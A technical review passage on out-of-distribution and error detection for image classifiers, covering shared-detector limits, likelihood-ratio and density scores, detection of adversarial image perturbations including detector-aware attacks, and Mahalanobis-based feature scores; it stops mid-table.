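Zhu and colleagues found that the ranking of two OOD scores reversed when they changed which images counted as normal. Using a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, they compared the highest class probability with GradNorm, a score based on the classifier's gradients. They measured the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95 percent of normal images. The highest class probability did 27.54 percent worse than GradNorm when all ImageNet test images counted as normal, but 16.55 percent better when only images the classifier labelled correctly counted. The usual test penalises a detector for flagging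 a normal image even if the classifier has mislabelled it, and the highest class probability tends to be low on such images.

### A limit on detectors shared by two classifiers

A detector that ignores the classifier makes the same decision about an input whichever classifier it protects. When two classifiers need different decisions for the same input, the detector must be wrong for one of them. A lower bound on the detector's error rate follows from this by a short derivation.

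Let m be a detector with a fixed threshold that protects two classifiers, f and g, where m(x) = 1 means that it flags x. Its error rate for f is

r_f = P(m(x) ≠ m*_f(x)),

which counts both the errors by f that it misses and the correct answers by f that it flags. Define r_g in the same way, and let A be the set of inputs that exactly one of the two classifiers labels correctly.

For every input in A, one ideal monitor flags it and the other accepts it. The detector must do one or the other, so it agrees with exactly one of them and makes exactly one mistake across the two classifiers. Inputs outside A can only add to the total. Therefore

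r_f + r_g ≥ P(A),

and at least one of the two rates is P(A)/2 or more.

For example, suppose that f and g are each 95 percent accurate and never make an error on the same input. Then P(A) is 5 + 5 = 10 percent, so the two error rates sum to at least 10 percent and one of them is at least 5 percent. Three possible detectors all reach this limit:

| What the detector flags | Error rate for f | Error rate for g | Sum |
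|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Only the errors of f | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| The errors of both | 5% | 5% | 10% |

In this case, no shared detector has a lower total error rate than one that never flags anything. This limit would apply even if both densities in the ratio were exactly right.

Using a separate threshold for each classifier helps somewhat. If the score ranks the errors of f as most suspicious, a threshold just below them gives f an error rate of zero, and flagging nothing gives g an error rate of 5 percent. The two error rates then sum to 5 percent. The sum cannot be lower, because a single ranking cannot put both the errors of f and the errors of g first.

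Real classifiers usually share many errors. If f and g are both wrong on the same 4 percent of all inputs, P(A) falls to 2 percent, and a detector that flags exactly the shared errors has an error rate of 1 percent for each classifier. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) reports that different ImageNet networks generally make very similar errors, so the example with no shared errors is an extreme case. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) measures P(A) directly, calling it "error inconsistency", and finds that it grows as the two models' training methods become more different.

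The difference can be large on images in an unfamiliar style. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) used several variants of ImageNet to test a standard ResNet-50 and CLIP-ResNet50, which had more diverse training data.

| Images | ResNet-50 accuracy | CLIP-ResNet50 accuracy | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer photographs, collected in a similar way | 72.4% | 59.5% | 12.9 |
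| Sketches | 24.1% | 35.5% | 11.4 |
| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 36.2% | 60.6% | 24.4 |

P(A) is at least as large as the difference in accuracy. On the renditions, a detector shared by these two classifiers must therefore have an error rate of at least 12.2 percent for one of them. Neither classifier is better on every kind of image, so the detector cannot be stricter with the same one throughout.

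The limit does not apply to inputs from new classes. Both classifiers always misclassify these inputs, so none of them belong to A. One detector can therefore be right for every classifier with the same list of labels.

### Whether to detect a new source or an error

Li and colleagues defend leaving the classifier out. In their view, OOD detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution, and a classifier trained only on normal data does not learn to do this. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that distinguish the two, and an aeroplane may happen to have some of those features.

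They give two further reasons. One is that uncertainty about a classifier's parameters shrinks as its training data grow. With unlimited normal data, this uncertainty would disappear, but inputs from other sources would still exist. The other is that engineers design classifiers to give the same answer when an object moves or the style of an image changes. The better this works, the less the classifier's output can reveal about such a change.

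Guérin and colleagues regard OOD detection as a substitute for the real task of catching the classifier's errors before they do harm. They see no need for a substitute when testing a detector, since the errors can be counted directly with labelled test data. Averly and Chao likewise hold that a detector should reject an input if and only if the classifier mislabels it.

The two aims agree about some inputs and disagree about others.

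| Input | Perfect OOD detector | Ideal monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a dog, labelled "dog" | accepts | accepts |
| Object from a class that was not in training | flags | flags |
| Drawing of a dog, labelled "dog" | flags | accepts |
| Ordinary photograph of a dog, labelled "cat" | accepts | flags |

The third row treats any change of source as OOD. If only new classes count as OOD, as in most benchmarks, a perfect detector accepts the drawing too. The disagreement in the last row remains under either definition.

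Averly and Chao's results show how a harmless change of style can distort a comparison. They used the highest class probability as the score and set the threshold to accept 95 percent of normal images. The detector then accepted 71.6 percent of the renditions with ResNet-50 and 92.3 percent with CLIP-ResNet50. By the standards of OOD detection, the score works much worse with CLIP-ResNet50. But CLIP-ResNet50 also labels many more renditions correctly, and rejecting those would discard correct answers. It still labels only 60.6 percent of the renditions correctly, so at least 31.7 percent of them were both accepted and mislabeled.

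Li and colleagues argue that engineers should decide whether they want a classifier that copes with a change of source or a detector that flags it. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging safety monitors by how well they detect OOD inputs. These positions are compatible if OOD detection and error detection are separate tasks, and the remaining dispute is which one a given application needs.

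A biologist looking for unknown bacteria wants to know where a DNA fragment came from. A fragment from a new genus is interesting whatever label the classifier gives it, and Yang and colleagues note that work on novelty detection usually treats new inputs as material for future learning. Someone who acts on the classifier's answer, such as the operator of a drone choosing where to land, mainly needs to know whether that answer is wrong, so a score that leaves out the classifier omits relevant information.

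The case for error detection is weaker when labelled test data do not represent later use. Engineers can count errors only on inputs they have collected and labelled, and a detector chosen for its performance on those may fail on a kind of input nobody anticipated. A test of whether an input came from a different source might catch the unanticipated input if the proxy resembles it. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD inputs when measuring errors. This reduces the problem, but someone must choose those inputs, much as someone must choose the proxy for a likelihood ratio.

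### Combining the two

When all OOD inputs belong to new classes, the probability of an error has two parts:

P(f is wrong | x) = P(OOD | x) + P(in-distribution | x) × P(f is wrong | x, in-distribution).

A likelihood ratio, together with an estimate of how common OOD inputs are, gives P(OOD | x). If every OOD input counts as an error, the total probability of an error is P(OOD | x) + P(normal | x) × P(f mislabels x | x, normal), and only the last factor depends on the classifier f. Suppose one input has a 30 percent chance of being OOD, and f would mislabel it 1 percent of the time if it were normal. The probability of an error is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01, or about 31 percent. A second input has only a 9 percent chance of being OOD, but f would mislabel it 40 percent of the time if it were normal, which gives 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.40, or about 45 percent. The ratio ranks the first input as more suspicious,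 although f is more likely to be wrong about the second.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, evaluate classifiers with two separate scores, one for the input's source and one for whether the predicted label is correct. The system accepts an answer only if both scores pass their thresholds. They illustrate why both matter with two ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. The one trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into each other, was better at detecting MNIST digits as OOD but worse at giving low confidence to its own errors. The classifier with ordinary training did better on the two tasks combined.

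With the best thresholds, two scores can never do worse than one, because an engineer can always set one threshold low enough to accept everything. In the experiments, adding an OOD score to the highest class probability helped noticeably when the OOD images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. One of the two measures uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, including the OOD images. An engineer would have to choose the thresholds without knowing what those images will be. Both scores came from the classifier, though a likelihood ratio could replace the OOD score.

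## What a data-only score can see of an attack on the classifier

An attacker studies the classifier f to decide how to change an input. A data-only score depends on f only through that change, so a likelihood ratio can detect the attack only when the change that fools f also makes the input look less like the normal data.

### How the score responds to a small change

For a small change δ, the log-likelihood ratio changes by approximately

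LLR(x + δ) − LLR(x) ≈ δ · [∇log p_in(x) − ∇log p_proxy(x)].

The gradient ∇log p_in(x) lists how fast the log-density under the first model changes with each pixel value, and ∇log p_proxy(x) does the same for the second model. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The classifier does not appear in the brackets, so it affects the result only through δ.

The two classifiers from the earlier example each check whether one of the input's two numbers is above 0.5. For the input (0.52, 0.52), subtracting 0.04 from the first number fools the first classifier, and subtracting 0.04 from the second number fools the second. If the entries in the brackets are 1 and 50, the first attack lowers the LLR by 0.04 and the second lowers it by 2. Both attacks are the same size and both succeed, but a detector is much more likely to flag the second.

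An image has many more numbers. The fast gradient sign method, a simple standard attack, moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. Let eᵢ be the rate at which the error changes with pixel value i, and let gᵢ be the matching entry in the brackets. To first order,

- the classifier's error rises by ε Σ |eᵢ|
- the LLR changes by ε Σ sign(eᵢ) gᵢ.

Suppose every eᵢ and gᵢ has size 1. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the error rises by 3,072ε because all the terms are positive. If the signs of eᵢ and gᵢ are unrelated, the terms for the LLR mostly cancel. Their sum is typically about √3,072 × ε, or 55ε, and is as likely to be positive as negative.

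In practice, a density model often reacts strongly to an attack. The first-order formula predicts almost no reaction because it leaves out curvature. Consider a simplified model that predicts each pixel value from earlier ones, with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 10 brightness levels out of 256. A prediction error of r contributes −r²/200 to the log-likelihood. Randomly adding or subtracting ε at each pixel value raises the average of r² from 100 to 100 + ε², even if the predictions stay the same. Over all 3,072 pixel values in the image, the log-likelihood falls by 3,072 × ε²/200 on average.

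| Change to each pixel value | Average fall in log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 8 levels | 983 |
| 2 levels | 61 |
| 1 level | 15 |

The log-likelihood of normal images under this model has a standard deviation of about 39. A change of 8 levels is therefore easy to detect, although a person would barely see it, while a change of 1 level cannot be distinguished from ordinary variation. Real images vary far more than images under this model, which hides small changes. But real models also predict smooth areas much more precisely, which makes noise there easier to detect.

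This calculation still doesn't use the classifier. The log-likelihood falls because the change resembles noise, and it would fall just as much if the noise caused no classification errors.

### A density model tested on attacked images

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) measured this side effect in *PixelDefend*. They trained a PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, without any information about the classifier or the attacks. They then attacked a ResNet classifier that labelled 92 percent of test images correctly. The attacks had full access to the ResNet's weights and could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels, about 3 percent of the full range.

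To turn the likelihood into a test, they ranked each new image among the N training images. If T training images have a likelihood no higher than that of the new image, its p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1).

With 50,000 training images, an image that ranks above only 499 of them has a p-value of 500/50,001, or about 0.01. If new images come from the same source as the training images, and the PixelCNN does not fit its training images better than new ones, every rank is equally likely. Flagging images with p-values of 0.05 or less then wrongly flags about 5 percent of normal ones. The p-values of unaltered test images were almost evenly spread, so the assumption about the PixelCNN's fit was roughly correct.

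The attacked images had systematically lower likelihoods than the originals. Song and colleagues also added random noise of up to 8 levels, which they treated as the weakest attack. The table shows how much each kind of change harmed the ResNet.

| Change to the image | ResNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 15% |
| Basic iterative method, which repeats that step in smaller moves | 0% |
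| DeepFool, which looks for the nearest error | 6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that works | 0% |

The p-values most clearly separated unaltered images from those altered by random noise, the fast gradient sign method or the basic iterative method. These changes are larger than those made by DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which the test detected less well. Detection therefore depended on the size of the change and not on how much it reduced the classifier's accuracy. Random noise was among the easiest changes to detect even though it reduced the ResNet's accuracy the least, while Carlini–Wagner was harder to detect and reduced accuracy to zero.

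Song and colleagues interpret the low likelihoods as a cause of the errors. Attacks made for one network often fool others, which suggests to them that adversarial images share properties that do not depend on the classifier. Low density could be one of these. The training data contains few examples from low-density regions, so all classifiers trained on it would be unreliable there. On this view, a detector doesn't need information about which classifier it protects. Song and colleagues assume that no classifier can give reliable answers outside the training distribution, and they call this assumption pessimistic.

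### Harmless noise also gets a low likelihood

Their own results on random noise count against this explanation. Unaltered test images averaged about 3.0 bits per dimension under the PixelCNN, and only 175 of 10,000 exceeded 4.5. With random noise added, 9,874 exceeded it. The ResNet still labelled 87.3 percent of the noisy images correctly, so a detector with its threshold at 4.5 would discard about seven correct answers for every error it caught among the noisy images.

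Song and colleagues reply that this tolerance of noise is a property of the ResNet, not the data. To show this, they describe a second classifier that copies the ResNet's answer for images below 4.5 bits per dimension and picks a random label for images above it. They calculate that the two classifiers have similar accuracy on unaltered images but very different accuracy on noisy ones.

| | Unaltered test images | Images with random noise |
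|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 92.0% | 87.3% |
| Modified classifier | 90.6% | 11.0% |

The example shows that the training data doesn't guarantee that a classifier will tolerate noise, and that a detector must take into account which classifier it protects. A detector should flag most noisy images for the modified classifier but accept most of them for the ResNet. Under the two-classifier bound, a detector shared by both must therefore be wrong on at least 38 percent of noisy images for one of them. The modified classifier is artificial, but real networks also differ in how well they tolerate noise.

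The noise raises the ResNet's error rate by 4.7 percentage points. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a few extra errors caused by changing random pixels should count as an attack. A density model's scores cannot settle this question, because the noisy images have low likelihoods regardless of how many the classifier gets wrong.

The p-value test is also one-sided. Song and colleagues note that the PixelCNN easily detects changes that lower an image's probability, but not changes that raise it. An attack that made an image smoother could therefore give it a higher p-value than the original.

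### Attackers who take the detector into account

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues repeated the detection experiment with a different PixelCNN. They set the threshold at 4.68 bits per dimension, which wrongly flags 1 percent of normal CIFAR-10 images. As before, the attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels.

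| Attacker | Attacked images detected |
|---|---|
| Ignores the detector | 99.7% |
| Takes the detector into account | 0% |

In the second case, the attacked images had higher likelihoods than the originals, but the classifier mislabelled them. Adversarial images therefore don't have to lie in regions of low density. The images in the first test had low likelihoods only because the attacker had no reason to keep their likelihoods high.

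Song and colleagues had expected such attacks to be difficult. They mainly proposed using the PixelCNN to clean each image before classification, and they failed to fool the combined system in about ten hours of computing on 100 images. They also argued that changes that fool the classifier have little connection to changes that fool the density model, because the two are trained separately. But if the connection is weak, a change can also fool the classifier without lowering the likelihood. When Uesato and colleagues tested the cleaning procedure, its accuracy was 75 percent against the original attacks and at most 10 percent against an attacker who took the cleaning into account.

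Uesato and colleagues use the term "obscurity" for the gap between a system's true worst-case error rate and the error rate that a particular attack reveals:

obscurity = true adversarial risk − risk measured with this attack.

Any attack gives only a lower bound on the true risk, because a stronger attack might find errors that it missed. The first attacker got 0.3 percent of attacked images past the detector and the second got all of them through, so the detector's obscurity to the first attack (the gap between the true risk and the risk that attack measured) was at least 99.7 percentage points. The 99.7 percent detection rate therefore mainly reflects how weak the first attack was.

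An attacker can also target the likelihood without trying to fool a classifier. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) describes such attacks on Glow and RealNVP, and concludes that the likelihoods of standard flow models may be unreliable. Adding attacked inputs to the training data made the likelihoods more robust while keeping them high for unaltered images. A log-likelihood ratio is the difference between two such log-likelihoods, and there is no obvious reason for it to be more robust than its parts.

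### Very small changes

The fall in log-likelihood shrinks quickly as attacks get smaller, but the harm to the classifier does not. In the simplified model above, reducing the change from 8 levels to 2 makes the fall sixteen times smaller. In Song and colleagues' experiments, changes of at most 2 levels still reduced the ResNet's accuracy from 92 percent to 10 percent with the basic iterative method and to 7 percent with Carlini–Wagner.

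Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, argue that images with such small changes are in-distribution. By their definition, an image stays in the same distribution if a change preserves its content. An in-distribution photograph of a dog therefore remains in-distribution after such a change, whatever label the classifier gives it, and a perfect OOD detector should accept it. Guérin and colleagues instead counted all attacked images as OOD.

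To support their definition, Chen and colleagues attacked classifiers with changes of at most 1 level and passed the attacked images to nine OOD detectors, each set to flag 5 percent of normal images. The detectors flagged between 4 and 13 percent of the attacked CIFAR-10 images and between 0.06 and 8 percent of the attacked CIFAR-100 images. The detector that uses the highest class probability had the lowest rate, far below its rate for normal images, presumably because the classifier was very confident in its wrong answers.

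All nine detectors use scores from a classifier, so the experiment does not directly measure what a density model would do. It shows that ordinary OOD detectors did not score the attacked images as unusual, which is weaker than showing that the attacked images come from the same distribution as normal ones. The simplified model suggests that a density model would also have difficulty detecting them, since a change of 1 level lowers the log-likelihood by less than half its standard deviation among normal images.

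### Errors on unaltered images

An attacker may not need to change the input, because every classifier with test errors mislabels some ordinary inputs and the attacker can choose one of them. A data-only score provides no basis for flagging such an input, because the input is unaltered and comes from the same source as the training data.

Suppose that the classifier mislabels a share e of normal inputs and that the detector flags a share φ of them. Even if every flagged input is an error, the share of normal inputs that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts is at least

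e − φ.

Song and colleagues' ResNet mislabelled about 800 of the 10,000 unaltered test images, and a detector with a threshold of 4.5 bits per dimension flagged only 175 images. At least 625 of the errors, or 78 percent, would therefore pass the detector. If errors were equally common among flagged and unflagged images, the detector would catch only about 14.

Some errors probably have low likelihoods, for example those on unusual or badly lit photographs, but a mislabelled photograph can also be typical. The true number may therefore lie between these extremes.

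A better density model would not solve this problem, because even a perfect OOD detector accepts these inputs. Guérin and colleagues also cite a result that, in spaces with as many dimensions as images have, new data almost never lie between the training examples. The classifier therefore has to extrapolate even on ordinary test images, and a high likelihood does not guarantee that it extrapolates correctly.

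This argument applies to an attacker who can choose freely among ordinary inputs. The ResNet already misclassifies about one test photograph in twelve, so such an attacker will soon find one. An attacker who needs the classifier to misread a particular road sign has less choice and will usually have to alter the sign or its image. The Uesato result covers that case, because the attacker there started from given images and still produced misclassified images with high likelihoods.

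### Whether a ratio detects less than a single likelihood

The PixelCNN experiments used one likelihood, while a likelihood-ratio detector subtracts a second. The second model is meant to cancel low-level statistics, so it might also cancel the signs of an attack.

The idea is plausible because a likelihood depends heavily on nearby pixels. In *Shaken, and Stirred*, Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) removed different parts of a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the effect on its likelihoods. Removing the shortcut connections that carry the finest detail lowered the likelihoods more than removing any of the other shortcut connections. Small noise-like changes disturb this fine detail.

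Umapathi and colleagues then built a ratio that keeps only the long-range part, using a single model:

log p(x) − log p(x′),

where x′ is a rearranged copy of the image, such as one turned upside down. A model trained on faces gave upside-down faces lower likelihoods than upright ones, but it gave traffic signs nearly the same likelihood either way. A high score therefore indicates that the image has the overall arrangement of a face. If an attacker adds noise to x, the same noise appears in x′, so it should lower both terms by similar amounts and mostly cancel.

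No published experiment appears to compare a ratio of deep generative models with a plain likelihood on the same attacked images. The closest is *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Density Ratio Estimates* (2017), which estimates a density ratio directly from samples to separate adversarial inputs from real ones, without using the classifier. The paper describes the method as effective, but also shows how an attacker could produce adversarial inputs whose probability density is closer to that of the originals. Its ratio has no background model to cancel low-level statistics, so the result does not establish how the two scores would compare on attacked images.

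What follows is therefore inference. The answer probably depends on the second model:

- **A model trained on noisy images.** With a mutation rate of 0.1, a perfect background model of the kind that Ren and colleagues use gives every possible pixel value a probability of at least 0.1/256, so one unexpected value can lower its log-likelihood to about −7.8 at worst. The full model has no such limit. Noise should therefore lower the full model's likelihood more than the background model's, and the ratio should still fall.
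- **A local model or a model of general images.** Both have learned that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so noise should lower their likelihoods about as much as the full model's. Much of the effect would cancel.
- **A file compressor.** Noise makes an image harder to compress, so the compressed length in the score of Serrà and colleagues rises along with −log₂ p(x). The cancellation need not be close, however. Umapathi and colleagues found single-colour images with almost identical compressed lengths whose log-likelihoods ranged from about −20,000 to 0.

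A smaller effect on the score does not necessarily make detection worse. Suppose the second model in the simplified example makes the same prediction errors but uses a standard deviation of 12 levels instead of 10. A change of 8 levels then lowers the LLR by about 300, compared with 983 for the log-likelihood. But the LLR also varies less among normal images, with a standard deviation of 12 compared with 39 for the log-likelihood. Both scores therefore fall by about 25 of their own standard deviations and detect the change equally well.

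A ratio would be worse at detecting attacks only if the subtraction removed more of the attack's effect than of the ordinary variation between images. Either result is possible with real models, because differences in image complexity make up much of the ordinary variation and a good ratio removes those too. In both cases, the attacker's choice of classifier affects the ratio only through δ, and an attacker who knows about the detector can also take the ratio into account.

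### Recent detectors of adversarial inputs

Most current detectors of adversarial inputs depend on a score computed or learned from the classifier's internal response, according to the review of earlier methods in *Learning to Verify* (2026). A few still use only the image.

*FeatureLens* (2025) computes 51 statistics of an image, including measures of its gradients, edges and texture, and trains a small model on them to tell attacked images from clean ones. Training therefore requires examples of attacks, and how well the model detects other attacks depends on how similar their traces are. *FeatureLens* lists poor stability across distributions as a weakness of detectors that use only the input.

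Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) present A4D, a detector that is not trained on attacks, in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*. A4D uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. It compares each image with ten descriptions, such as "An image with high-frequency noise", and combines the ten results into one score. It learns how to combine them from only 200 clean images. The score is data-only because A4D never uses the classifier under study, although it is not a likelihood.

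They tested it on attacks against four classifiers of small ImageNet photographs. The table shows the AUROC for some of the attacks and the average over all seven attacks. Projected gradient descent is a version of the basic iterative method that starts from a random change to the image.

| Classifier under attack | Projected gradient descent | Basic iterative method | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Average of seven attacks |
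|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.925 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.980 | 0.963 | 0.863 | 0.856 | 0.933 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.773 | 0.786 | 0.925 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.954 | 0.832 | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.850 |

The rows differ because the classifier affects a data-only score indirectly. The detector is the same in every row, but the same attack method produces different perturbations for different classifiers, and those for ConvNeXt-Tiny were usually harder to detect.

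The differences between columns match the pattern in the PixelDefend experiments. Krakover and colleagues found that Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool make changes that follow the edges in the image, whereas the other attacks make changes that look more like noise. A simple wavelet-based estimate of the noise in an image reached an AUROC of 0.974 for projected gradient descent on Wide-ResNet but only 0.505 for Carlini–Wagner. A4D did better on these attacks, so CLIP must respond to something besides the amount of noise.

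Krakover and colleagues tested A4D only against attacks that ignore the detector. The earlier PixelCNN detector also looked almost perfect before anyone tested it against attacks that took it into account. Krakover and colleagues also chose the ten descriptions by how well they worked on validation images. The wording matters a great deal, since the description "A noisy image" was useless for detecting any of the attacks.

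A detector can also use a diffusion model to detect attacks without being tied to one classifier. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 detector of this kind and describes it as vulnerable to attackers who use diffusion models themselves.

Their own method tests a batch of inputs instead of judging each one separately. It compares recent inputs with a reference set of clean ones and raises an alarm if the two groups differ, with a false alarm rate of about 5 percent. USAD reads the internal features of the classifier under study, so its results do not carry over to data-only scores. It does show how much depends on the attacker and the batch. With changes of at most 4 levels and batches made up entirely of attacked CIFAR-10 images, the detection rates were:

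| Images in the batch | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker takes it into account |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

Detection rates fall when attacked images make up a smaller share of the batch. In batches of 50, an attacker who ignored the detector triggered the alarm 90 percent of the time when 60 percent of the images were clean, but only 35 percent of the time when 80 percent were clean. An attacker who needs only one success could hide one attacked image among many clean ones.

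Zhou and colleagues point out that their test checks for a difference between two groups of inputs but does not establish that an attack caused it, so a harmless change in the incoming images can also trigger the alarm.

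## Scores computed from the classifier itself

A classifier-dependent score uses the outputs or internal activations of the classifier under study, f, so replacing f can change an input's score. The outputs are the simplest starting point because f already computes them for every input.

### Class probabilities and entropy

Let y(x) be the list of probabilities that f gives to its K classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016 that a detector should flag inputs whose highest class probability is low. Another common score is the entropy of the list,

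H(y(x)) = −Σ yₖ(x) log yₖ(x),

which is 0 when f gives all the probability to one class and log K when it spreads the probability evenly.

With two classes, both scores rank inputs in the same order, but with three or more they can disagree. An input with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a lower maximum probability than one with (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so it looks more suspicious by that score. But its entropy is also lower, at 0.69 compared with 0.95, so it looks less suspicious by entropy.

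Zhang and Wischik observe that an entropy detector is also a likelihood-ratio detector, with the proxy

p_proxy(x) = exp(H(y(x))) × p_in(x) / Z.

Here Z is the average of exp(H(y(x))) over normal inputs, and dividing by it makes the total probability equal to one. The log-likelihood ratio is then

LLR(x) = log p_in(x) − [H(y(x)) + log p_in(x) − log Z] = log Z − H(y(x)).

The density p_in cancels, so nobody has to model it. Since log Z is the same for every input, a low LLR means a high entropy, and only the classifier's output affects the ranking.

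With ten classes, exp(H) lies between 1 and 10, so the proxy OOD data is the normal data reweighted to make the most ambiguous inputs up to ten times as common relative to the clearest ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, entropy is the best score for detecting data from this proxy. This result does not apply to house numbers, which are not ambiguous photographs of animals or vehicles. Any other positive function could replace exp(H), so almost any classifier score is equivalent to a likelihood ratio for some proxy, and this equivalence does not show that the score is good.

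The cancellation also removes information. In the earlier example of two bacterial genera, the classifier gave genus A a probability of 99.99 percent for a DNA fragment that fitted both genera badly. The entropy of that output is about 0.001, close to the minimum of zero, and only p_in would have revealed the bad fit.

### Confident answers on unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues looked for such failures in trained networks. They trained a small network, LeNet-5, to tell automobiles from trucks and then tested it on images of dogs. It labelled many dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

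Larger networks also made confident predictions on unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on three OOD datasets, with thresholds set to accept 95 percent of normal images. Detectors based on the highest class probability accepted 66.5 percent of the OOD images on average. Entropy and two related scores also accepted more than 60 percent. All of these scores barely separated one class of texture photographs, "striped", from normal images.

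Output scores can also wrongly flag normal images as out-of-distribution, because a classifier's uncertainty can be justified even when an image contains only known classes. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects but have only one official label. Output scores distinguished these photographs from ones of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem with text. They used BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of normal sentence pairs, four output scores accepted between 95.0 and 95.7 percent of pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, so the scores did not distinguish SNLI from the normal data. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so BART may have classified many of its pairs correctly, and an error detector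 should accept those.

### Mahalanobis distance

A classifier's internal activations contain more information than its class probabilities. Most methods use the layer just before the output, which turns an input x into a list z of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, often called features.

Lee and colleagues proposed the best-known score of this kind in 2018. An engineer computes the average feature list μ_c of each class c in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around these averages. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

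M_c(x) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

and the detector flags inputs that are far from even the nearest class. If the features vary independently, M_c is the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by that feature's variance. Suppose that one feature is 3 above the class average with a standard deviation of 1, and another is 10 above it with a standard deviation of 10. Their contributions are 9 and 1, so the smaller deviation counts for more because it is more unusual.

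If the features of each class follow a Gaussian, the log-density of z under class c is −½ times the distance M_c(x), plus a constant. A Mahalanobis detector therefore applies the plain low-density rule to features instead of pixels.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

In 2021, Jie Ren, who had also led the 2019 work on likelihood ratios, and several co-authors added a second Gaussian. They fitted it to the features of all the training data together, ignoring the labels. If M₀(x) is the squared distance under this Gaussian, the relative Mahalanobis distance is

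RMD(x) = min_c M_c(x) − M₀(x).

The log-likelihood ratio of the nearest class's Gaussian to the overall Gaussian is

LLR(x) = −½ [min_c M_c(x) − M₀(x)] + constant,

so a high RMD corresponds to a low LLR. The overall Gaussian has the role of the background model, but it needs no noisy images or additional data.

The subtraction helps when many features have nothing to do with the classes. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 features vary in the same way within each class as they do overall. For normal inputs, these features add about 990 to M_c, with a standard deviation of about 44. If an OOD input's other ten features add 30 to its distance from the nearest class, this variation hides the increase. But the 990 features add the same amount to M₀, so subtracting M₀ removes the variation.

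Unlike a ratio of two image models, this ratio changes when the classifier does, because both Gaussians describe the features of one particular network. Take again two classifiers of pairs of numbers, where f uses only the first number and g only the second. In the training data, both numbers cluster around 0 and around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each cluster. The variance over both clusters is then 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26. For the input (1.0, 0.5), the scores are:

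| | Classifier f | Classifier g |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Squared distance to the nearest class | 0 | 25 |
| Squared distance under the overall Gaussian | 0.96 | 0 |
| RMD | −0.96 | 25 |

The input is typical for f but lies exactly on the boundary between the two classes for g.

The relative distance ignores features that don't distinguish the known classes, even though an OOD input may differ in exactly those features. In Li and colleagues' tests on new classes similar to those in ImageNet, it did better than the plain distance with ResNets, but with vision transformers it was only negligibly better and sometimes worse.

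Li and colleagues also measured how much a better choice of features could help. They compressed the features of normal and OOD images to between 32 and 256 dimensions and chose the number of dimensions that gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. Choosing dimensions this way requires OOD data, and the 32 dimensions that helped most with one OOD dataset made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

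### Information missing from the features

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. To illustrate this, they trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy, and used dogs as the OOD data. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing.

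If the classifier produces the same features for two images, no score based on those features can separate them. A detector that uses the whole image could still tell them apart if its density models capture the difference, which is an advantage of leaving the classifier out.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the features of normal and OOD images to estimate how much information is missing in larger networks. Even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained with DINOv2, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on new classes similar to those in ImageNet. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any feature-based detector. This is a little too strong, because a nonlinear detector might find differences that a linear one misses, and earlier layers may contain information that the last layer has lost.

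### Densities of features and of pixels

Yang Song, who led the PixelDefend work, later co-wrote *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020), which applies the density model to the classifier instead of the image. The paper gives two reasons for this change: images have too many dimensions to model well, and a model of p(x) contains no information about the classifier.

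Their detector passes the training images through the classifier and fits a mixture of 100 or 1,000 Gaussians to the resulting features, without using labels. It flags an input if its features have low density under the mixture. They compared this with the likelihood from a PixelCNN trained on the images themselves. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the normal data. "Calibrated confidence" is the highest class probability, adjusted to match the classifier's accuracy more closely.

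| Classifier | Score | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
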